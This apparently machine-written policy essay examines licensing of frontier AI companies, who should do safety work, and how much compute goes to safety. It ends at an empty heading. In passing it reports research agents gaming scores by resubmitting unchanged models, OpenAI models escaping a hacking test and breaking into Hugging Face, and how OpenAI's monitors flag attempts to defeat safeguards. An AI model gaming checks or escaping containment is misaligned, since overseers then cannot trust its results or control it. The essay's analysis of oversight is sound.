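# Licensing AI companies: can it make safety pay, and should the companies do the safety work?

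## What does it mean to license an AI company?

A licence is official permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. Airlines, power stations, drug makers and banks all need one, and the authority that grants it can also refuse, suspend or withdraw it. Since 2023, some politicians, researchers and company executives have proposed requiring licences for the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Such a company would need a public authority's approval before training a new model, or before releasing it. Supporters fear that future models could help someone make a biological weapon, attack important computer systems or escape human control.

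### The companies and their safety work

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of frontier developers in the United States at five to ten, and the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

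"Most capable" is too vague for a statute, and a more precise line has proved hard to draw. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues defined a frontier model in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) as a highly capable general model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They chose "could" because many precautions have to start before anyone knows what a model can do, but they acknowledged that their definition was not precise enough for regulators to use.

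Legislators have usually decided which AI models to regulate by how much computation went into training them. A California bill of 2024, which the governor vetoed, set the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that OpenAI soon afterwards released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below that threshold. They would regulate by company instead, and offer as an illustration any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development. They take no position on what duties those companies should have. The choice between regulating companies and models matters for licensing because losing a licence that covers the whole company would do a developer much more harm than losing one that covers a single model.

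Safety work is the research, testing, safeguards, monitoring and security meant to keep a model from causing serious harm. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2023), includes an example of each from the company's work on GPT-4, its leading model at the time.

Alignment research is the study of how to make a model do what its developers and users intend. For GPT-4, OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and further training makes better answers more likely. Dangerous-capability testing looks for things that a model should not be able to do. An outside group, the Alignment Research Center, made a preliminary check of whether GPT-4 could carry out certain actions on its own. As a safeguard against misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and by the company's own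 figures it refused more than 99% of requests for forbidden content. People who try to get around such refusals often succeed, and *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for AI rules based on those in aviation, notes that many new methods appear every month.

Monitoring begins once customers start using the model. OpenAI used automated detection and human reviewers to find users who broke its rules, then warned or took action against them. Security protects the model's "weights", the long list of numbers that determine how it behaves. The weights are a single computer file, and a thief who copies it has the model without paying to train it. OpenAI therefore kept the weights of its most powerful models within the company and its partner Microsoft, and sold access to the models over the internet.

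OpenAI spent more than six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 after training it and before releasing it. Such a delay is expensive for a company with rivals, because it earns nothing from the finished product while still paying for wages and computing time.

### Why a careful company may still do too little

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people outside the company that causes it and so doesn't appear in the company's accounts. The usual example is factory smoke, which the neighbours pay for in laundry and doctors' bills.

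Suppose one more round of testing would cost a frontier developer $50 million and prevent $200 million of expected harm, of which the developer would bear only $10 million, through lawsuits and lost customers. The public and the company together would gain $150 million from the testing, but the company alone would lose $40 million, however conscientious its managers are and however well they understand the risk.

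*Certified Safe* applies this reasoning to AI. It argues that large-scale risks fall on whole populations while developers and users collect most of the rewards, and concludes that direct government regulation is the main remedy. The reasoning seems right about which way the imbalance runs, but it doesn't show how large the imbalance is, because nobody can reliably price the harms and negligence law already makes the company bear some of the cost. A licence would give the company something more to lose, namely the business it could not do without one.

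### A licence and its weaker relatives

People in this debate use "licensing" loosely, and several milder arrangements have similar names. These arrangements differ in what a company must do and what happens if it does not.

| Arrangement | What the company must do | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary certification | Nothing, by law. It may invite an outside body to check it against a standard. | It goes without the certificate and carries on as before. |
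| Registration | Tell an authority who it is and what it is building. | It faces a penalty for not registering. Nobody has judged whether the model is safe. |
| Disclosure duty | Report or publish certain facts, such as test results or accidents. | It faces a penalty for silence or falsehood. An honest report of poor safety breaks no rule. |
| Product approval | Show, for each product, that it passes a safety review. | That product stays off the market. The company can go on selling its others. |
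| Licence | Get permission before it starts, and keep meeting the conditions. | It may not start, or must stop. |

Product approval is a form of licensing in which the permission belongs to the product. In American aviation, a manufacturer proposes an aircraft design, agrees with the regulator on ground and flight tests, and carries them out on prototypes. It may build and sell the aircraft only after the regulator has confirmed the results. Permission can also belong to the company, as in European Union banking, where the bank itself holds the authorisation and a supervisor that withdraws it ends the bank's whole business.

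Most regulation lets a company operate without prior approval. A law sets a standard, and an authority that discovers a breach can publish the company's name or fine it. Anderljung and colleagues place this approach between voluntary certification and licensing, and note that it penalises failure only after it happens. Under a licence, the company has to show beforehand that its precautions are adequate, so the regulator no longer has to discover that they aren't. That is a large advantage where one failure could be catastrophic. The drawback is that every company has to wait for approval, including those whose precautions are already adequate.

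The names are a poor guide to which arrangement a law creates. US laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs and toxins must "register" with the government, but they must also follow handling rules, carry out security risk assessments and submit to inspections. A law amounts to licensing if an official can refuse permission and the company must then stop.

### Permission to train and permission to release

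A licence for AI could apply at two points. A deployment licence would cover releasing a finished model to the public, much as a drug company may sell a medicine only after trials. A development licence would cover training the model.

Release is the more familiar point for a regulator to step in, but Anderljung and colleagues give several reasons why a deployment licence may not be enough. Thieves can steal a model before its release. Companies use new models internally and try them out on small groups well before launch, so the moment of deployment is hard to identify. A company might also never release a model, and instead use it privately to develop other products. Aviation has a precedent for stepping in earlier. In the United States, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone may fly it, even for a test.

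Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, adds hardware as a third point at which a licence could be required, and uses Microsoft and OpenAI to show how this might work. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer the finished model to customers. A single licence with conditions for every stage would also work.

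When a company applies for a development licence, the model does not exist yet, so the regulator cannot test it. The regulator has to judge the company instead, on its security against theft, its record-keeping and its plans for assessing risk. *Certified Safe* describes how permission to train a model could be followed by permission to release it. A company that plans a very large training run first submits the model's details, a timetable, a forecast of what the model will be able to do, and proof of its safety and security measures. If the regulator authorises training, it and the company use the training period to list the requirements for release, with an experiment to check each one. The company runs the experiments after training and the regulator verifies them. The model may then go on sale, under stated conditions and with continued monitoring.

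All of this depends on the experiments being informative. Smith, who favours licensing, said the science of testing AI models was in its infancy at the start of 2024, and noted that leading developers were still discovering safety problems and new abilities after release. A regulator with weak tests would approve dangerous models and delay harmless ones, and might not know it had made either mistake.

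### Where the proposal came from

The idea reached the American Congress a few months after the launch of ChatGPT. On 19 April 2023 Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, told a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing that "we need a licensing regime". He was worried mainly about security, because others could steal and misuse American models. He wanted the government to be able to stop the free sharing of models above a certain size and capability.

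Altman made the better-known appeal on 16 May, before a Senate judiciary subcommittee. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms, according to the official record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*. Altman proposed a new agency to license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", with power to take the licence away; tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself out of its developer's control; and audits by independent experts. He told another senator that the scheme was meant for much more powerful future models, not the models of that day. Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether a company would not have some incentive to do things right "if you could actually be taken out of business", and Altman agreed that it would.

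Of the other two witnesses, Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, wanted a review like the one for medicines. A developer would present a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI, though she accepted that some tools might need a licence. Altman's written testimony was softer than his spoken answers. It recommended "licensing or registration requirements", which are very different under the distinctions above.

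The paper by Anderljung and colleagues followed in July. Its 24 listed authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not every author endorsed every claim. They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where other methods looked inadequate, and warned that applying it to the models of 2023 could impose burdens out of proportion to the danger.

In September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a broader U.S. Senate framework. It covered general-purpose models such as GPT-4, which already existed, and high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Companies would register with an independent oversight body, and their licences would depend on having programmes for risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and incident reporting. The senators proposed letting the body audit applicants but did not specify when it could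 refuse or withdraw a licence.

Altman's support did not last. When senators asked him in May 2025 about government approval of models before release, he called it "disastrous", as Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) reported. At the same hearing, he and three other technology executives urged a hands-off approach (Lima-Strong, 2025, in *Transcript*). The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* describes OpenAI as supporting testing and disclosure but resisting any requirement for prior approval. The 2023 testimony therefore shows where the proposal came from, but it is weak evidence of what the companies would accept now.

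The case for licensing AI companies depends on two claims. The first is that the companies should make their models safe because they have the money, computing power, staff and access to models to do it. The second is that companies that do this work will fall behind, because a rival that tests less can release sooner and spend the savings on a better product. If both claims are right, a licence that binds every company might remove that disadvantage. The case is much weaker if competition rewards safety or if someone else could do the work better.

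## Why should the companies themselves do the safety work?

Safety work needs somebody to pay for it, somebody to do it and somebody to judge whether the result is good enough. A factory may pay for the filter on its chimney while a contractor installs it and a public inspector measures the smoke. Frontier developers could also take on one of these roles without the others. People who want them to take on more argue mainly that developers have the ability, are responsible for the risk and learn of dangers before anyone else.

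### Ability

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that frontier developers are "best placed to innovate on safety practices". The developers employ many of the leading safety researchers, pay much higher salaries than other research institutions, and can give their staff unrestricted access to the models. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind GPT-4's refusals, came out of OpenAI.

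Of the companies' advantages, access would be the hardest for outsiders to match. A developer has each model for weeks or months before the public does. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that after release the developer also holds usage records, safety incident reports, the data used to adjust the model's behaviour and internal test results. An outsider can question a released model but can't find out how often it gives dangerous advice to ordinary users.

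The evidence from publications is more mixed. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They classed 1,178 of them as work on safety and reliability, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies. Yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for their safety papers than any of the universities. This is only modest evidence that the companies' research is better, because work on a famous product may attract more citations than its quality deserves.

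Much of the companies' ability to do safety work comes from things they could share. A university team with the same model, records and computing time could do many of the same experiments, and a government willing to match the salaries could hire some of the same people. A good deal of safety work does have to happen on the companies' models and with their cooperation, but their ability to do it doesn't mean their own employees must do all of it.

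A company that can do the safety work won't necessarily do it. Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest and that the market will push them to spend too little on safety. They propose that the law set broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risk to an acceptable level, and let companies find the methods. A detailed rulebook would give a company no reason to look for a better method than the one prescribed. Regulators would supervise closely, perhaps with staff permanently in the developers' offices, and rules would become more specific as knowledge improved. Schuett and colleagues admit that poor incentives could undermine either approach, since a company might interpret a principle to suit itself or follow the letter of a detailed rule while defeating its purpose.

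### Responsibility

Under the polluter-pays principle, whoever creates a hazard bears the cost of controlling it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted the principle for environmental policy in 1972. The arguments for it are that it is fair, because the polluter takes the profit, and efficient, because the product's price then includes the cost of making it safe.

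Frontier developers choose to build their models and collect the revenue. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that they also control much of the risk. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them.

The polluter is harder to identify when several parties contribute to one harm. Suppose a criminal breaks into a hospital's computers using an app that a small firm built on a frontier developer's model. The criminal, the small firm, the developer and perhaps the hospital all had a chance to prevent it. Strauss and colleagues note that the safeguards in a developer's own chatbot may be missing when another firm connects to the model directly. Safety then becomes that firm's job, and there is little or no published research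 on how well such firms do it.

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed putting the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost, because that party will then take the precautions worth taking. If 5,000 hospitals could each defend themselves against AI-assisted attacks for $100,000, or $500 million in all, and the developer could give the same protection with a $20 million misuse filter, the developer is the cheapest cost avoider. But if a criminal got in because a hospital never changed a default password, the hospital is the cheapest cost avoider.

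By this test, the developer should usually do the work of preventing the harms that most worry supporters of licensing. The potential victims of an engineered disease or an uncontrolled AI system can do little in advance, while the developer can act once for everyone. There are other candidates, such as the firms that sell synthetic DNA, which can screen their orders. The developer also has to pay before the harm happens. Schuett and colleagues warn that some of these harms could cost more than a developer could compensate, which would leave part of any later bill unpaid.

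This is a strong argument for making developers pay for safety work, but it gives little reason for them to do the work themselves, since a company can meet its responsibility by paying somebody else.

### Information

Months before any official knows a new model exists, its developer may discover that it can plan a cyberattack. The law could require the developer to report what it finds. A more demanding law would require the developer to make a safety case, which is meant to show that the model is safe enough.

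*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches what a safety case might contain. The case begins with an objective, such as keeping the chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The developer then argues that the model isn't capable enough to cause such an event even if it tries, and breaks this argument into claims about particular dangerous abilities. The evidence includes test results, outside testers' reports and a forecast of later improvements. The case also states the conditions under which the argument holds, including a margin for about a year of expected improvement, after which the developer must write a new case. The developer writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator decides.

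The reviewer starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe. This matters because knowing about a danger can be expensive for a company. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) recount that asbestos manufacturers were among the first to notice lung disease in their workers and that Exxon's scientists accurately predicted global warming, but the companies did not disclose the findings. They also describe allegations by four Meta employees that company lawyers advised researchers against gathering sensitive data, including data on children who used Meta's virtual-reality headsets. The employees also said Meta had deleted evidence of harm. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

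A company can gain by not looking for danger if the regulator has to prove it. When the company has to prove safety instead, every test it has avoided weakens its case. I think this is the best reason for the reversed burden of proof, and it holds even if the company is much better informed than the regulator.

A safety case can still mislead, because the company chooses which evidence to present. Critics of the method in other industries say it can create false confidence. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to show reliably that a much more dangerous future system is safe. They also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

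### When money buys research directly

A company that doubled its safety budget a few years ago could not have quickly doubled its safety work, because specialists were scarce and much of the extra money would have gone on competing for the same people. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment research has far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them.

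AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little oversight, loosen that limit. Wen and colleagues had agents research how to train a strong model using supervision only from a weaker one, which stands in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. Nine agents worked for a combined 800 hours, and their best method closed 97% of the gap between the starting point and a model trained on correct answers. Anthropic put the cost at about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. At that rate, $1 million buys about 45,000 hours.

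A larger experiment followed in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten faults that existing tests can measure. These faults included deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, revealing private information and obeying harmful requests that a user has disguised. The faults were in small models that anyone can download.

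For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, looked at the scores and tried again. A method's score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed, so a method that raised the model from 50% to 80% on a test closed 60% of the gap. Each fault had three to five tests, and a method scored zero overall unless it improved the model on all of them. The researchers also kept one test hidden from the agents.

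The leading methods improved the hidden-test result for all ten faults. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed more than 80% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for the human ideas. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, not counting the chips, compared with $150 for a researcher.

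The comparison is tilted in the agents' favour, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct one. The researchers had up to eight hours for an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. In the web version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the retrained models also followed instructions less well in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, though each drop was within the margin of error. Monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score.

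Another test was closer to commercial practice. An agent running on a different model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours retraining an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The retrained model scored 65% on an alignment audit, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full training. A university could have run the main experiment, because the small models are free and anyone can pay to use the agents, but only Anthropic could have run this test, because it required access to the early version of Opus 4.8. Automation therefore weakens the part of the ability argument that rests on scarce specialists, but not the part that rests on access.

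It also makes a legal duty to spend money on safety more useful than it would have been in 2023, at least for faults with a reliable test. Without such a test, the agents had nothing to aim at. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute, argues that work on the harder problems could go badly wrong even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. Some research tasks have no clear standard of success, and people are unreliable judges of them. An agent trained to win human approval on such tasks will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss.

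They also worry about how to combine the evidence. If five studies each have a one in ten chance of wrongly finding a model safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is one in 100,000. If copies of one agent did all five studies and share a blind spot, that chance could be close to one in ten. Research done this way gives people more results to judge and makes those results harder to evaluate.

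### What companies study and what they publish

Agents work on the problems a company gives them, and companies find some problems more attractive than others. A model that follows instructions and doesn't insult customers is easier to sell, so training and testing for those qualities partly pay for themselves. Research on whether a chatbot makes its users dependent is less attractive, because it might end with advice to make the product less engaging.

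Company research fits this explanation. Strauss and colleagues found that it increasingly concentrates on alignment and pre-release testing, and that work on bias now comes only from universities. Just 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or legal liabilities. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that addiction and users' loss of skills are similarly neglected.

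Commercial motives can't be the whole explanation, because the universities' figure was only 6%. A lack of data on how people use the models probably also holds academics back. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which covers a wider set of papers, suggests that the whole field is narrow. Of the 2,182 safety papers it counted from 2020 to 2025, by authors of every kind, 72% were about the inner workings of models, attacks on them or alignment training, and about 1% studied people. Only 28 dealt with any of the subjects closest to the case for licensing: biological risk, dangerous-capability testing, deception by models and methods of controlling them. A count of research papers would miss some work on these subjects, though, because companies report it in documents that accompany their models.

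University of Sydney (2018) researchers reviewed 36 studies of corporate influence on research in other industries, and 19 showed companies favouring questions about things they could sell. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that 40% of projects paid for by food companies looked at lack of exercise as a cause of ill health, while 10% looked at highly processed food. This focus can distort what the public knows without anyone falsifying results, because lack of exercise does make people ill.

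Companies also influence which results appear, and how. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example from Meta. One of its studies of the benefits of Facebook accepted a result as real if chance alone would produce it less than 10% of the time. When Meta worked with academics on the 2020 American election, the team used stricter standards. Leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump, which the team judged not significant after a correction raised the probability of such a result arising by chance from 1.5% to 7.6%. Under the looser standard, it would have counted as an effect. There are good reasons to correct when a study tests many outcomes at once, which is part of the difficulty, because choices that are each defensible can together bias the results in one direction.

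The best measurements of how company funding affects research results come from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review by an international network that assesses medical evidence, drew on 75 papers comparing studies paid for by drug and device makers with other studies. The company-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. Standard checks of research quality did not explain the difference. These figures are a warning about AI research, but they can't be used to estimate its bias, and the AI studies count topics rather than measure whether companies' results are slanted.

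Independent experts might correct such a slant, but there may not be enough of them. Developers can outbid universities for staff, and *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) notes that academics who study language models increasingly need company data and computing power. Ties to industry are also common in social media research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in leading journals and found that 49% had recent ties to technology companies, though a reader could have identified such ties in only 20%. About a third of the academic editors had ties as well. Industry ties were unusually common in papers on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in papers on how the platforms themselves work.

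### Who should pay, do and judge?

The companies' case for being left in charge is weakest when it comes to judging whether their own models are safe enough, because they lose revenue whenever they decide that one isn't. They are best suited to paying for the safety work, for the reasons Calabresi gives. The work itself has to be shared. Companies must protect their own model weights and monitor their own customers, but outsiders with proper access could do much of the testing and nearly all of the research on AI's social effects.

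Splitting the roles helps less if the company still pays the people who do the work and sets the terms. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 prominent trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Companies may prefer to be the sole funders of trials they expect to succeed, so the difference doesn't prove that shared funding reduces bias. Even if it does, the rate of favourable results is still very high with mixed funding.

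A public body could weaken the connection by choosing the research questions while the companies pay for the work. Schuett and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes might name the main areas of research, and perhaps the share of resources developers should devote to each. Such a licence condition would help most with research that has no commercial value, since companies will do profitable research anyway.

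The regulator or outside evaluators who judge the work also need to see the tests that went badly. Chen and colleagues had each agent describe its method in a short paper before training began, then froze the text so the agent could not rewrite its reasoning once the score was known. Medical researchers register trials in advance for much the same reason. A licensing authority could ask developers to register their safety tests before running them, and then to explain what happened to any tests missing from the safety case.

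## How much of their money and computing power goes to safety?

AI companies rarely disclose how they divide their computing power. The clearest figure for safety comes from Anthropic, which estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development computing power in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. It published its figures that September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

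### One week at Anthropic

The 6% is a share of research compute, so it excludes the compute used to answer customers' questions. Filters that check those answers for misuse are safety work, but their compute would normally be counted as part of serving customers. The figure also leaves out wages. An expert who spends a month planning how to test a model's knowledge of viruses may use almost no compute, so a company could hire hundreds of such experts without noticeably raising the share.

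A week is a short sample, and one large experiment could change the result. Much also depends on how Anthropic separated safety from other research, since one project can serve both. Anthropic made the July estimate itself, though it plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor figures like this one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research and development took about 12% of the same compute, twice the share for safety.

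### What 6% is worth in dollars

*Leading AI companies*, a dataset from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that went to research and development, 6% of that half would be about $300 million for the quarter.

Half is an assumption, and other figures suggest it may be too low. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on running models for customers, which puts the research share at about 60%. Epoch called the estimate somewhat speculative because it relied on press reports of the company's accounts. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) used the registration statement Anthropic filed for a public share offering, and found that at least 73% of the company's compute spending in the first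 half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That share includes serving free users and the staff's own use of the models, so it is probably too high for research alone.

| Share of compute spending that goes to research | Safety compute per quarter | Safety as a share of all compute spending |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (assumed) | $300 million | 3.0% |
| 60% (Epoch AI, for 2025) | $360 million | 3.6% |
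| 73% (all but paying customers, from Gan) | $440 million | 4.4% |

Every row assumes that the July week was typical and that a dollar buys the same amount of compute throughout the company. The second assumption is doubtful. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's filing, reports that the quarter's bill included $5 billion for short-term compute, which cost much more than the same compute under a multi-year contract. If safety researchers mostly used the cheaper compute, their share of the money would be below 6%.

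Safety work may now cost Anthropic about $300 million a quarter, which is about 70% of the $433 million it spent on compute in all of 2023. But TMTPost's report puts compute at 58% of quarterly revenue, which implies revenue of about $17 billion a quarter, and $300 million is less than 2% of that. The share is the better guide to whether safety is keeping up with the work that makes models more capable, but whether safety researchers can run the experiments they want depends more on the dollar amount.

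In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that about 10% of this went to the final training runs for models it released. The rest paid for smaller experiments, artificial training data and models it didn't release. Final training runs took 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers. If Anthropic resembles OpenAI, its safety work uses more than half as much compute as the training runs that produce its finished models. Safety experiments compete for chips mostly with other experiments.

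### Monitoring is a running cost

In August 2026, OpenAI published a larger percentage for something different, the compute used to monitor its models. The month before, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking skills had escaped from the test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described a new monitoring system and estimated that it uses roughly 20% as much compute as the models it watches.

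Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every word or word fragment it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These search the model's actions and available reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. The most serious alerts go to staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI requires this monitoring when its stronger models use tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations, and whenever its Astra model uses tools. The cost varies a good deal by type of work.

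Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 40 of them to run models that need monitoring. A monitoring overhead of 20% adds 8 units. If the company doubles its use of those models, the overhead rises to 16 units, although nobody has learned anything new about safety. A research project, by contrast, is done once, and the company can apply a successful method to every later model. High monitoring overhead may therefore mean that a company is careful, or only that it makes heavy use of dangerous models. OpenAI's 20% overhead and Anthropic's 6% don't show that OpenAI does three times as much for safety. OpenAI's overhead is also separate from the 20% of its compute that it pledged to alignment research in 2023.

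Neither percentage includes the cost of delay. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Fortune, 2026), experts estimated that the compute for investigating the incident cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is small compared with the quarterly sums above. The delay may have cost far more if it let a rival release first. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI does not plan to charge customers for the monitoring, so that expense comes out of its own margin.

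### What the publications show

Publications are easier to count than computing power, and *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covered 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index. It used a Google language model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, about making models more capable, or about something else. It then tracked how the share of each company's work that was about safety had changed over time.

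Anthropic has a stronger reputation within the AI safety community than OpenAI or Google DeepMind. In this count, however, its safety share fell steadily, while OpenAI's rose and Google DeepMind's seemed to rise a little. According to the analysis, someone who judged Anthropic and OpenAI only by their recent output might rank them equally.

I wouldn't put much weight on that ranking, which is better evidence of what the companies like to publicise than of how they use their staff. It counts a short blog post the same as a year's research, and it cannot include unpublished work. Companies seldom publish the research that most improves their best models, so safety looks like a bigger part of their work than it is. Other errors make safety look like a smaller part. Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate website that the count missed, and Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science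 that has little to do with its leading language models.

Counting staff would answer that question more directly. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) think it is relatively straightforward for a company to track how many researchers it has and how it distributes its compute. They suggest that outside groups could estimate both from public sources in the meantime.

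### Proposals for a minimum share

In 2024 the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That is more than five times Anthropic's 6%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a budget includes wages and "ethical use" is broader than safety. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed minimum shares of compute for safety research and for customers.

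Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead limit the compute that goes into making models more capable. Larsen and Dean's summary of the plan (2026) considers a cap of 15% from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay by a year the point when AI research begins to accelerate itself dramatically. Companies could use the freed compute for customers or for safety.

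Nobody has measured how much extra safety a minimum share would buy. Gan offers a model of one scenario, an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing the top human experts. At the start, 50% of compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Gan assumes that half of what a company learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from things like studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, *s*:

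rate of learning compared with the start = ½ + ½ × √(*s* / 5%)

Doubling the safety share to 10% speeds up learning by only about 20%. Giving safety a third of all research compute would raise its share of total compute to about 18% in this scenario and speed up learning by almost 50%. The formula is an assumption, but it shows why a company that triples its safety compute should not expect three times the safety.

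A fixed share may also be less effective than spending more on safety early. Gan starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe, taken from an AI Futures Project example, and asks what a regulator could achieve if customers gave up 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have received over the period. A steady safety share of about 15% lowers the risk to 58%. Spending 26% at first and 5% later lowers it to 52% with the same loss of services, because early discoveries provide protection from then on. Early spending also works better when the starting risk is 25%. I trust the ranking of these results more than the percentages.

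Compute for safety research can come from customers, who then get less service now, or from capability research, in which case customers wait longer for better models but safety researchers gain time. In Gan's model, taking it from capability research means giving up less once capability research uses more than about 64% of all compute, however much compute customers could eventually use. Anthropic's accounts for 2026 suggest that it may have passed that point, but this is uncertain because the amount of compute that goes to free users is unknown.

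### Why a quota invites relabelling

The company in the earlier example spends $5 billion a quarter on research compute, including $300 million on safety. To reach one third, it would need about $1.67 billion of safety work. It could move the additional $1.37 billion from other experiments or find that much existing work that it can plausibly call safety.

A company could raise the safety percentage it reports to the public without adding any safety, because many existing projects could be relabeled as safety work without lying. Training a model to follow instructions helps with both safety and sales. Testing whether a model can break into computers reveals a danger, and also shows engineers which skills to improve.

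This overlap is a problem even if every company is honest. Gan also simulates a regulator that has to set the shares before it knows how well safety research works. Where safety work does nothing for capabilities, not knowing this adds at most 0.15 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe at the 11.5% sacrifice. Where safety work does improve capabilities, it can add as much as 5.9 points, because the regulator overestimates how much its rule will delay new models and so requires less safety work than it could have.

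A compute quota also favours expensive projects, even when cheaper ones would be more useful. Anthropic's successful experiment with nine AI research agents cost about $18,000, or roughly 0.001% of a $1.67 billion target. A company short of its quota at the end of a quarter would get closer to it by rerunning a very large experiment than by running a small, useful one.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition of capability research that still works when companies reframe their projects to suit it. They would accept wrongly counting some harmless work to avoid leaving out real capability research. Counting everything an AI company does would be the safest rule, but a limit would then restrict safety work as well. Their strict definition makes relabelling harder, but a company would get no credit for work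 that improves both safety and capabilities, some of which may be very valuable.

### What a better measure would record

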